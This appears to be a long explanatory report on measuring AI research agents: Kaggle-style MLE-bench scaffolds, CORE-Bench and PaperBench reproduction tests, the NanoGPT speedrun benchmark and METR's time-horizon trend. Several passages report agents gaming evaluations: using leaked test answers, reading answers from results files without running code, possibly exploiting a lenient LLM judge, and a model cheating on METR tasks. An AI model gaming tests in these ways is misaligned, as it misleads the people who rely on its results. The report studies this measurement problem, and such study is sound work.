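Scaffolds affect scores in Kaggle-style competitions as well as in paper reproduction, and the Kaggle results include an unusual number of comparisons between scaffolds. Chan and colleagues ran the same model, GPT-4o, in three of them. It won medals in 0.8% of attempts with the scaffold from MLAgentBench, 4.4% with the general-purpose OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. The first two often stopped early, sometimes within minutes. AIDE, built for Kaggle contests, writes several draft solutions and then repeatedly prompts the model to repair or improve them until the time runs out.

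Replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview inside AIDE raised the score from 8.7% to 16.9%. Giving GPT-4o six attempts at each contest and counting the best one raised it about as much, to 17.0%. Extending a single GPT-4o attempt from 24 hours to 100 raised it only to 11.8%.

Later leaderboard entries continue the pattern. With o1-preview, R&D-Agent scored 22.4%, about five points more than AIDE. The four entries listed with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 38.7% and 59.6%. Two of them are the first and second versions of Famou-Agent, which were submitted eleven weeks apart and each ran for 24 hours. The second version scored 16 points higher than the first, a gain of about 0.65 units on the ability scale. That is nearly two-thirds of the record's rise between September and January. Better scaffolds could therefore account for most of the autumn speed-up, although Famou-Agent's code isn't public, so outsiders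 can't check what changed.

Differences in running time and helper models make other comparisons less clear. The lowest Gemini 2.5 Pro entry had only 12 hours, while Neo had 36. PiEvolve scored 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24, while MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12. PiEvolve also uses GPT-5 for some of its parts, so its score doesn't reflect its main model alone.

*ScienceFlow* (2026) describes some changes developers made to scaffolds. MLE-STAR, the basis of two of the Gemini 2.5 Pro entries, searches the web for suitable models because agents tend to use familiar, outdated ones. MLEvolve can combine ideas from separate lines of work, while earlier scaffolds extended one line at a time.

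Better models also helped. *MARS* (2026) compares two models in the same scaffold and environment, AIRA-dojo, on the 15 high-complexity contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro won medals in 20% of runs and Gemini 3 Pro in 31%. On the same contests, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 produced a valid submission in only a third of its runs, but two-thirds of those submissions won a medal. A newer model or a better scaffold could raise its medal rate considerably just by producing valid submissions more often.

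### Taking a scaffold apart

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) investigated which parts of a scaffold produce the gains. They treated an agent as a search through possible solutions. A search policy decides which solution to work on next, and operators are the instructions the model follows to draft, repair or improve a solution. AIDE's greedy policy always works on the solution with the best score so far. The alternatives they tested sometimes return to weaker solutions or combine two solutions.

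Their best agent raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite from 39.6% to 47.7%, but little of the gain came from the search policy. With AIDE's original operators, more elaborate search policies didn't raise the score. New operators combined with the old greedy policy raised it by about six points, and tree search then added about two more. The new operators prompt the model for simple solutions first and more complex ones later. They also limit how much of its earlier work the model sees, so a request for a new idea doesn't include the full history of its attempts. In *FML-bench* (2026), a simple greedy agent likewise did nearly as well as the best tree-search agent on 18 machine-learning research tasks.

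Moving AIDE to a different computing environment had a larger effect than either change, raising its Lite score with o1-preview from 35.2% to 45.9%. The new environment had a much more powerful graphics processor, an H200, and sturdier software, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Chan and colleagues had found that GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor, so the faster chip may not be the main reason. A ten-point gap between two leaderboard entries can therefore come from the computing environment rather than the model or the search method.

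Agents also lose medals by choosing the wrong solution to submit. An agent can't see the test answers, so it judges its solutions on validation data, a part of the training data that it has set aside. After many rounds of improvement, the solution with the best validation score may just happen to suit that sample. In AIDE's runs, validation scores kept improving while test scores levelled off. Toledo and colleagues calculated that picking each agent's final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Submitting the top three solutions by validation score and counting the best would have raised it by about ten.

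DrivenData's *AI Agents in Data Science Competitions* describes the same weakness on another contest site, where agents often submitted a worse version than one they had already made. A scaffold that is better at choosing which version to submit can win more medals even if the model writes the same code.

Agents can also be compared with older automation tools. *AgentGA* (2026) made this comparison across 16 contests, using Kaggle's own rankings. AIDE beat 57.6% of human entrants on average, about the same as the 57.9% beaten by AutoGluon, a tool that tries out and combines standard models without a language model. AgentGA, a newer scaffold running on the same model as AIDE, beat 71.1%. At least on these contests, an agent needed a good scaffold to do better than conventional software.

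### Leaked answers

Four of MLE-bench's 75 contests give the agent files that contain the test answers or information that makes them easy to work out. In one, agents must predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, and a field in the data gives the username of the person who sent the pizza. The others involve recognizing gestures, locating smartphones and marking structures in kidney images. In three other contests, the best human score is barely above the median, so a tiny improvement can decide a medal.

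Two agents, Disarray (77.8%) and LoongFlow (62.7%), used leaked answers, according to their developers. The best score without such a disclosure is 61.3%. But the four contests that OpenAI lists as leaky make up only 5.3% of the test, so Disarray would still have scored about 72% if it had failed all four. Unless there are leaks that OpenAI hasn't listed, most of Disarray's lead must have another source, perhaps its use of four strong models together.

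Entries without a warning may also be affected, because OpenAI relies on developers to notice and report the problem. An agent that trained on every column of the pizza data could get a perfect score without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version of MLE-bench because changing the contests now would invalidate existing entries.

A later paper, *EurekAgent* (2026), reports medals in 86% of contests, but that is six of seven selected Lite contests with one run each, so the result can't extend the record. Famou-Agent 2.0 won medals in five of the same seven (71%).

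Chan and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o had benefited from seeing the contests in its training data. They found no link between the model's familiarity with a contest's web pages and its performance. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to hide where the contests came from, the medal rate barely changed, from 8.5% to 8.4%. This is fairly reassuring for GPT-4o, but it is little evidence about the models behind the 2026 scores, which had later training data and may have seen discussions of MLE-bench itself.

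### Agents in live contests

A contest that is still open avoids most of these problems, because the organizers haven't released the answers and there is no winning solution to memorize. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered an agent in eight Kaggle contests that were still running. The agent used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and ranked above 92.6% of human competitors on average. Its best result was 4th among 1,966 teams, and its weakest, relative to the size of the field, was 22nd among 167.

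By MLE-bench's cut-offs, all eight places would have earned at least a bronze medal, yet the same system won medals in only 36% of the 75 old contests. The live results call for caution because other teams could still improve before the deadline. Two of the live contests also had fewer than 70 teams, and another belonged to Kaggle's Playground series, which is meant for practice. CoMind starts from code and ideas that other contestants have posted publicly, so its rank partly reflects their work, though human contestants do this too. It had the same kind of help on the old contests, so this doesn't explain why it did so much better on the live ones.

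Agents' results look weaker in more competitive contests. *KompeteAI* includes a test on recent contests with large prizes, in which its agent finished far behind the top teams. Its developers attribute this to the demands of such contests, which include generating artificial training data and finding outside datasets.

People directing agents have done better. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes a three-month contest on predicting underground geology in which his team came 93rd out of more than 6,000. He decided what to try, and agents wrote essentially all of his code. An engineer writing for NVIDIA won a Playground contest in March 2026 by guiding agents in a similar way. The winning entry combined 150 models chosen from 850, far more than one person could comfortably write by hand in a month.

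Outside Kaggle, one report describes an agent working without such direction. According to PulseAugur's *AI agent tops OpenAI hiring competition with autonomous research*, an agent from Weco, the company behind AIDE, ran for 22 days in an OpenAI recruitment contest where people and the agent built on each other's entries. It set 7 of the contest's 47 records, more than any human participant.

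## Can agents reproduce published research?

Another test is whether an agent can reproduce a published result. Suppose a paper reports that a new training method recognizes lung disease in scans with 91% accuracy. If the researchers have released their code and data, an agent can install the software, run the program and check whether it also reaches 91%. If the agent has only the paper, it has to write the program from the description. Running existing code is mostly a matter of getting other people's software to work, and may take a person a few hours. Rebuilding the work takes an expert at least several days. Both are easier than original research because somebody else has already chosen the question and the method.

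### Running the researchers' own code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests the easier job, reproducing a paper's results using its own code. It uses 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code together with what is needed to run it. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half are for testing them. The researchers ran each paper's code three times and wrote questions about the output, such as a network's accuracy after ten rounds of training or a correlation shown in a plot. An agent passes only if it answers every question about a paper correctly. Each answer must fall within a range calculated from the three runs, which allows for results that vary by chance.

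The questions are the same at all three difficulty levels, but the agent gets less help as the difficulty rises. At Easy, it receives the finished output and only has to find the answers. At Medium, it receives a Dockerfile, which is a script for building the required software environment, and instructions for using it. At Hard, it receives the code, the data and a README, and has to work out which libraries the program needs, install compatible versions and find the command that runs it.

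The best agent in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. It passed 60% of the test papers at Easy, 58% at Medium and 21% at Hard. Agents evidently had little trouble running a supplied command but struggled to set up the software. They often tried to install the same library repeatedly until they used up their budget. Raising the limit from $4 to $10 per paper only lifted GPT-4o's Hard score on the development papers from 26% to 31%.

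The scaffold was already important. CORE-Agent added hints about common mistakes and an automatic check of the answer file to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. These changes took a few days. Without them, GPT-4o scored 7% at the Hard level.

### A different scaffold and a corrected answer key

Scores at the Hard level rose over the following year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached 36% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and Opus 4.1, released in August, reached 51%. Both ran in CORE-Agent, which the team had by then rebuilt on another software library, making it a different program from the earlier CORE-Agent.

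Then, in early December, the team declared the test solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025). The team had just reported a score of 42% for Opus 4.5 in the CORE-Agent scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher, ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the automatic grader was rejecting correct answers. After the team checked the answers by hand, the score rose to 95%. With the model unchanged, the new scaffold added 36 percentage points and the corrected grading about 17.

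Some of the grading errors occurred because the range of accepted answers was too narrow. When a program had given exactly the same result in all three of the team's runs, the grader rejected answers that differed only by a tiny rounding error. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. These problems affected eight papers. The team also removed a ninth, whose dataset was no longer online. Such errors were hard to notice in 2024, when most agents failed long before producing an answer to grade.

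Carlini ran three older models in Claude Code as well. These are the scores before any correction of the grading:

| Model | Released | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51% | 42% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44% | 62% |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42% | 78% |

The record score alone suggests a sudden jump. It rose by about 1.3 units on the logistic curve's ability scale from September 2024 to August 2025, then by another 1.2 units in about four months, when it went from 51% to 78%. By AI Impacts' method, that put the record roughly six months ahead of its earlier trend. But scores in CORE-Agent did not jump, and Opus 4.5 did worse there than Opus 4.1.

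The Claude Code scores rose from 47% to 78% in six months, which reflects real progress in the models. Half of that gain came between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but the difference between those two models is seven papers out of 45, and each model was run only once, so it is weak evidence that progress sped up.

Kapoor did not know why the scaffold made so much difference to Opus 4.5 and so little to Opus 4.1. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones. The team also corrected the grading only for Opus 4.5's answers, so the 95% is not comparable with the earlier scores. Some of those would presumably rise under the same correction.

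### What a second version of the test revealed

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Hard tasks by reading records of what the agents had done. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. The shortcuts often let an agent read the answer from a results file already in the folder, without running the code. Grading errors had made agents look less capable than they were, and shortcuts had made them look more capable. The corrected test, version 1.1, has 39 tasks, ten of them new.

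Agents saturated this version too. Opus 4.6, using the CORE-Agent scaffold, passed all 39 tasks, and four other agents passed 38. OpenAI's models generally improved with each release when run in the company's Codex scaffold at the same reasoning setting: GPT-5 scored 85%, GPT-5.1 87%, GPT-5.2 95%, GPT-5.3-Codex 97% and GPT-5.4 95%.

GPT-5's score suggests that a model able to do most of this work existed months before anyone declared the test solved. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and in CORE-Agent it had passed only 27% of the original test. The tasks and grading differ between the two versions, and Codex itself has probably improved since then. Still, part of the apparent jump in December came from a delay in discovering what existing models could do.

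The corrected test also complicates Kapoor's explanation. On version 1.1, Opus 4.5 scored 82% in CORE-Agent and 90% in Claude Code, a gap of 8 points, compared with 36 on the original test. The grading errors may have lowered CORE-Agent's score more than Claude Code's, or CORE-Agent may have changed again. But the gap was still large for GPT-5.4, which scored 95% in Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent.

Nadgir and colleagues found a plausible reason in how agents responded to broken code. Agents that repaired the specific fault succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote the program from scratch succeeded 68% of the time. Agents repaired the fault directly in 82% of cases with Codex and 49% with CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent also led models to read numbers off chart images far more often. This worked well after a clean run, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned the original code.

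To check whether agents had only become good at this particular set of papers, the team assembled 19 tasks, mainly from engineering, physics and economics. Twelve Codex agents scored between 84% and 100%. The team had removed five tasks after examining failures, and checking only failures for faulty tasks tends to raise scores, but the agents' ability clearly extended beyond the original three fields.

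Despite high average scores, the agents were poor judges of their own work. In repeated runs, they passed 93% of the time but reported 32% confidence on average. Their confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it would not help a researcher decide which reproductions to double-check.

CORE-Bench also leaves out much of what makes reproduction difficult. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) objects that CodeOcean favours projects that already run. Siegel and colleagues chose the site partly for that reason, because checking about a hundred ordinary papers by hand would have taken too long. They also excluded code that takes more than 45 minutes to run. Papers that aren't selected this way can be much harder to reproduce. Siegel and colleagues found that only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data in a 2022 machine-learning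 reproducibility challenge were fully reproducible.

A small trial by Nadgir and colleagues came closer to ordinary work. Five of the paper's authors tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, including papers that nobody had confirmed as reproducible. They worked alone in 25 sessions and with GPT-5.4 in another 25. The sessions without the agent took 2.1 times as long, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, compared with none of the sessions with the agent. In 19 of its 25 sessions, the agent needed no help after it was started. The trial measured only time because there were no verified answers to check the reproductions against.

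### Rebuilding the work from the paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sets the harder task. It uses 20 papers selected for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), on subjects from reinforcement learning to image generation. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and may browse the web but not look at the authors' own code. It must write all the code itself, including a single script that runs the experiments. Starace and colleagues then run that script on a fresh machine, so an agent can't get credit for results it simply typed into a file.

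Few attempts succeed completely, so PaperBench gives partial credit. Each paper has a rubric, a tree that divides the work into smaller and smaller requirements. Starace and colleagues wrote the rubrics with the papers' authors. Together, the rubrics end in 8,316 items that a grader can mark as passed or failed. For 3,674 of these, the grader judges whether the code for a step looks correct, for 4,076 whether the script ran the step, and for 566 whether the result agrees with the paper. Each item and branch has a weight, and a branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

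A small rubric for the lung-scan paper might have two branches, one for the method with a weight of 2 and one for the experiment with a weight of 3.

| Branch | Requirement | Weight | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Code for the standard training method | 1 | yes |
| Method | Code for the new training method | 2 | yes |
| Method | Code that randomly rotates the scans | 1 | no |
| Experiment | Code for comparing the two methods | 1 | yes |
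| Experiment | The script trains and tests both | 1 | yes |
| Experiment | The new method wins by about the reported margin | 2 | no |

The method branch scores (1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 75%, and the experiment branch scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 50%. The paper's score is the weighted average of the two:

score = (2 × 75% + 3 × 50%) / 5 = 60%

An attempt can therefore score 60% without confirming the paper's main finding. The published figure is the average over all 20 papers, so a paper with 69 items counts as much as one with 1,963.

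### A language model as judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, instead. For each requirement, the model receives the requirement, the paper and the most relevant files, and marks the requirement as met or not met. Grading one attempt this way costs about $66.

To measure the judge's accuracy, the team had people grade attempts at five papers and compared their verdicts with the judge's. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's passes that were deserved with the share of deserved passes that it found. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scored 0.49. The o3-mini judge scored 0.83 and got about one verdict in six wrong. The larger o1 scored 0.84 but cost more than ten times as much.

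The judge was best at checking results (0.94) and worst at deciding whether code was correct (0.72). That weakness matters because agents earned nearly all their credit for code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main comparison, scored 35% on the code items, under 2% on execution and under 1% on results. Random grading mistakes would largely cancel out over hundreds of items. But if the judge tends to accept convincing code that doesn't work, an agent could gain points by writing more of it, without replicating more. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such loopholes.

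### PaperBench scores, early and late

With a limit of 12 hours per paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall, OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and none of the other four models reached 10%. Most of the models stopped early, claiming to have finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. When Starace and colleagues changed the scaffold to remove the option to stop and prompt the models to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 16.1%, reversing their order.

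For a human baseline, eight machine-learning PhD students and graduates attempted four of the papers, and they could use AI assistants. Three people tried each paper, and only the best of the three continued after a week. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first but made little progress after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. RE-Bench had shown the same pattern, with people overtaking the agents after about eight hours.

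Even the experts scored only 20% on execution and 9% on results, compared with 72% on the code items. An agent could beat their overall score of 41.4% by writing a lot of correct code and still be unable to finish an experiment, so a score above the human baseline wouldn't mean that agents can replicate papers.

There is also a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code items and runs nothing. The same o1 agent that scored 24.4% on the full test scored 43.4% on this one. Across papers, the two scores were only weakly correlated, and Starace and colleagues fitted this line to o1's results:

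full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 5 points

By this formula, a Code-Dev score of 93% would correspond to about 47% on the full test, but the formula is a line fitted to one model from 2024, so it is unreliable for scores this high.

Websites that collect benchmark results now list scores of 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 93.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. Whether either score comes from the full test or the code-only variant, which judge graded it, and whether anyone outside the model's developer has checked it have not been confirmed. The difference between 21% and 93% therefore can't yet be treated as a measure of progress.

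OpenAI's own series is better documented but narrower. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI says it ran its models, with web browsing switched off, on the ten of the 20 papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data. GPT-5.2-Codex beat all the company's earlier models on this subset. In another OpenAI test, on 30 Kaggle contests, it did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its advantage didn't extend to all machine-learning work.

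Leakage may also inflate later scores. Code for nearly all of the 20 papers is online. It probably did not help the models of early 2025, because the papers were so recent, but newer models may have learned from it.

### Repeating the records of the NanoGPT speedrun

If the published result is a faster program, researchers can grade an agent's reproduction by timing it instead of using a judge. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. Between June 2024 and May 2025, successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to under three. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned this history into 19 tasks. In each task, the agent starts from one record-holder's code and tries to match the next record.

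The agent may get no hint, or a description of the improvement as pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), as ordinary text or as a short paper. It can also get several of these together. The score is the fraction of the human speedup that the agent recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the next is 8, and the agent's program takes 9.2, the agent has recovered 0.8 minutes of the 2-minute improvement, or 40%.

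The agents used o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, none of them recovered more than 20% of the speedup on average. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered about 40%, and with all three descriptions it reached 46% in the best scaffold. A precise description of the answer therefore made more difference than the choice of scaffold, but even with one the agents did not recover more than half of the speedup. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it broke the program while attempting a complicated change.

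Research builds on earlier results, so Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini work through the records in order, each time starting from its own previous program. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the human code instead, it recovered about 60% of the second, so small shortfalls in one step had made the next much harder.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the speedrun results provide a baseline but don't show a trend. Newer models would very probably do better, judging by their progress on Anthropic's test of speeding up a similar training program. But leakage could inflate their scores, since the winning speedrun code is public and even the models Zhao and colleagues tested may have been trained on some of it.

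## How long a task can an agent complete, and did the growth speed up?

Medal rates, replication scores and training speedups use different scales, so nobody can combine them into one record, and agents have saturated several of the tests within two years. METR's time horizon avoids this by rating every task by the time a skilled person needs to do it. Models that can do a few seconds of work can then appear on the same chart as models that can do a full day's work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls this chart the most famous in AI.

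### Turning success rates into hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. RE-Bench supplied its seven machine-learning problems, each rated at eight hours. Another 97 tasks came from HCAST, which mixes machine learning with general software work, cybersecurity and reasoning. HCAST tasks take people between a minute and 30 hours. Writing a program to convert data files from one format to another, for example, takes 56 minutes. The last 66 tasks are single steps that take a programmer up to 30 seconds, such as spotting which of four files is a shell script. The paper included them because the oldest models fail at almost anything longer. Only RE-Bench is wholly about machine learning, so the time horizon describes software work broadly.

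METR first times people on the tasks. Its testers had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

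Next, each agent attempts every task about eight times, and METR records each run as a success or a failure. If a task gives partial credit, a run counts as a success when its score reaches a threshold based on human performance. On RE-Bench, that threshold is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log horizon − log human time)))

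METR chooses the horizon and slope that best match the results. When a task's human time equals the horizon, the chance of success is 50%. Ho and colleagues fit nearly the same curve to whole benchmarks, but they infer a task's difficulty from how AI systems perform, while METR bases it on how long people need.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, the curve gives these chances:

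| Human time | 10 min | 20 min | 50 min | 100 min | 200 min | 500 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 88% | 80% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 20% |

The gap between the two horizons in this example is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both grew at almost the same rate. The suite was too small to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

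*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler account of the same data, in which an agent runs a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed number of minutes. Under that rule, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, but in METR's figures it is 17% to 25%. Agents therefore fail more short tasks, and complete more long ones, than they would if the risk were constant. This may be partly because tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for models.

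*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. An agent might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a human expert four hours, and METR would still count it as a four-hour task.

### From minutes to a working day and beyond

The values below up to Opus 4.5 come from new estimates that METR (2026) published in January 2026, based on a revised suite of 228 tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

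| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58–170 minutes |
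| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The intervals of GPT-5 and o3 overlap, so we can't tell from the table whether GPT-5 was ahead on this kind of work. The table is better evidence about the trend. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI systems, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth from one model to the next would look much the same. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single value.

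In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. That drop is about a quarter of a doubling, or less than a month of progress at the fastest rate METR has reported, and it is small compared with the estimate's interval of 5 to 66 hours. The table's values up to Opus 4.5 predate the correction, so the most recent of them are probably a little high.

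Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's, though o1 was failing at harder tasks. The simple fifty-step calculation leaves out recovery from mistakes, so it would miss progress like the drop in repeated actions.

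### Doubling times and the choice of a starting date

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. They noticed that o3 was already well above this trend. The January 2026 update reports much shorter doubling times for recent models, and they depend on where the data begin:

| Data from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
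|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The differences between these rates are large enough to affect planning. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Counting from Opus 4.6's release in February 2026, the horizon would reach one month in early 2028 at the slowest of the revised rates, in mid-2027 at the middle rate and around the start of 2027 at the fastest.

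The starting date matters so much because the horizon hardly moved between March 2023 and May 2024. A straight line from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of 151 days. Starting from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 gives 116 days, and starting from GPT-4o gives 93. The three starting models have nearly the same horizon, so a later start fits nearly the same growth into less time, 18 months from GPT-4o compared with 32 from the first GPT-4.

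The evidence favours a lasting speed-up, to a doubling about every four months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon went from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling every 113 days. If the March correction lowered Opus 4.5 by as much as Opus 4.6, the figure is still under 130 days. These are rough calculations from two models with wide intervals. If the flat stretch had been an ordinary lull and the faster growth after it only catching up, the old doubling time of about 200 days would still be the best guide. But growth should then have slowed again once models had caught up with the old trend, and it didn't. The 89-day figure probably overstates the speed-up.

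Part of the measured speed-up comes from changes to the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, some because they were confusing or easy to reward-hack. On the new suite, the estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, but considers this worth accepting for a better suite.

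METR moved its tests to different software at the same time, which could have changed the scaffold's effect on scores. To check, it ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new software. GPT-4o scored 6 minutes in the old software and 5 in the new, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56 and 57, and o3 116 and 119. The new software therefore explains very little of the faster growth.

A more serious doubt is whether the scale works in the middle. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI systems fairly well overall, but barely between about 2 and 30 minutes. If a 2-minute task and a 30-minute task are almost equally hard for a model, a small gain in ability can move its horizon across the whole range, which would count as nearly four doublings. Models passed through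 this range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up after 2024 may come from the scale. This problem can't explain the later climb from 60 to 320 minutes, which was entirely above the range.

Epoch AI also found an acceleration in several other capability measures, at about the time that reasoning models appeared in 2024.

Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for a one-time jump above the new trend. Before the correction, its horizon was 2.7 times that of Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier. By AI Impacts' method, that puts it seven months ahead of the trend since 2019, just under four months ahead of the trend since 2023 and less than two months ahead of the trend since 2024. The result can therefore look like a leap or roughly as expected, depending on the trend used. The lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours, almost exactly the estimate for Opus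 4.5, so the data are also consistent with no gain.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, starting from Opus 4.5's five hours and allowing for a possible speed-up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12 hours literally, because the test was nearly saturated.

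Fitting a logistic curve requires failures as well as successes. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies near or beyond the suite's longest tasks, so the fit has to extrapolate. A few lucky or unlucky runs can then move the estimate by many hours. The revised suite has 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The extra tasks helped with Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of its interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, but for Opus 4.6 the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

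In its February progress report, METR (2026) says that most of the tasks driving the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less, and that it needs harder tasks as AI systems improve. Few tasks in the suite exceed 16 hours, and METR excludes models with longer horizons when it fits its trend line. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows the same rule in its own projections. The rule keeps unreliable values from distorting the line, but it also means the line can't show whether growth sped up or slowed down after the strongest models passed 16 hours in the spring of 2026.

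Cheating made the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon came out at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, which would take about a year and a half at one doubling every four months.

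There is no clearly right way to score a run in which the model cheats. Counting it as a failure lowers the measured horizon, though the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success raises the horizon, which then partly reflects skill at finding exploits. Leaving the run out gives a result in between, but the remaining runs may no longer be a fair sample, since a model might cheat most on the tasks it finds hardest. Because there are so few long tasks, a few cheating runs can determine the result.

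### How well does human time measure difficulty?

METR treats the time a human needs for each task as an exact number, although it may rest on one or two people or on a researcher's estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%. METR also averages only the successful human attempts, though people who fail at a task would often have needed longer than those who succeed. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a reported horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

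The doubling time was much steadier, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. An error affects the growth rate only if it differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

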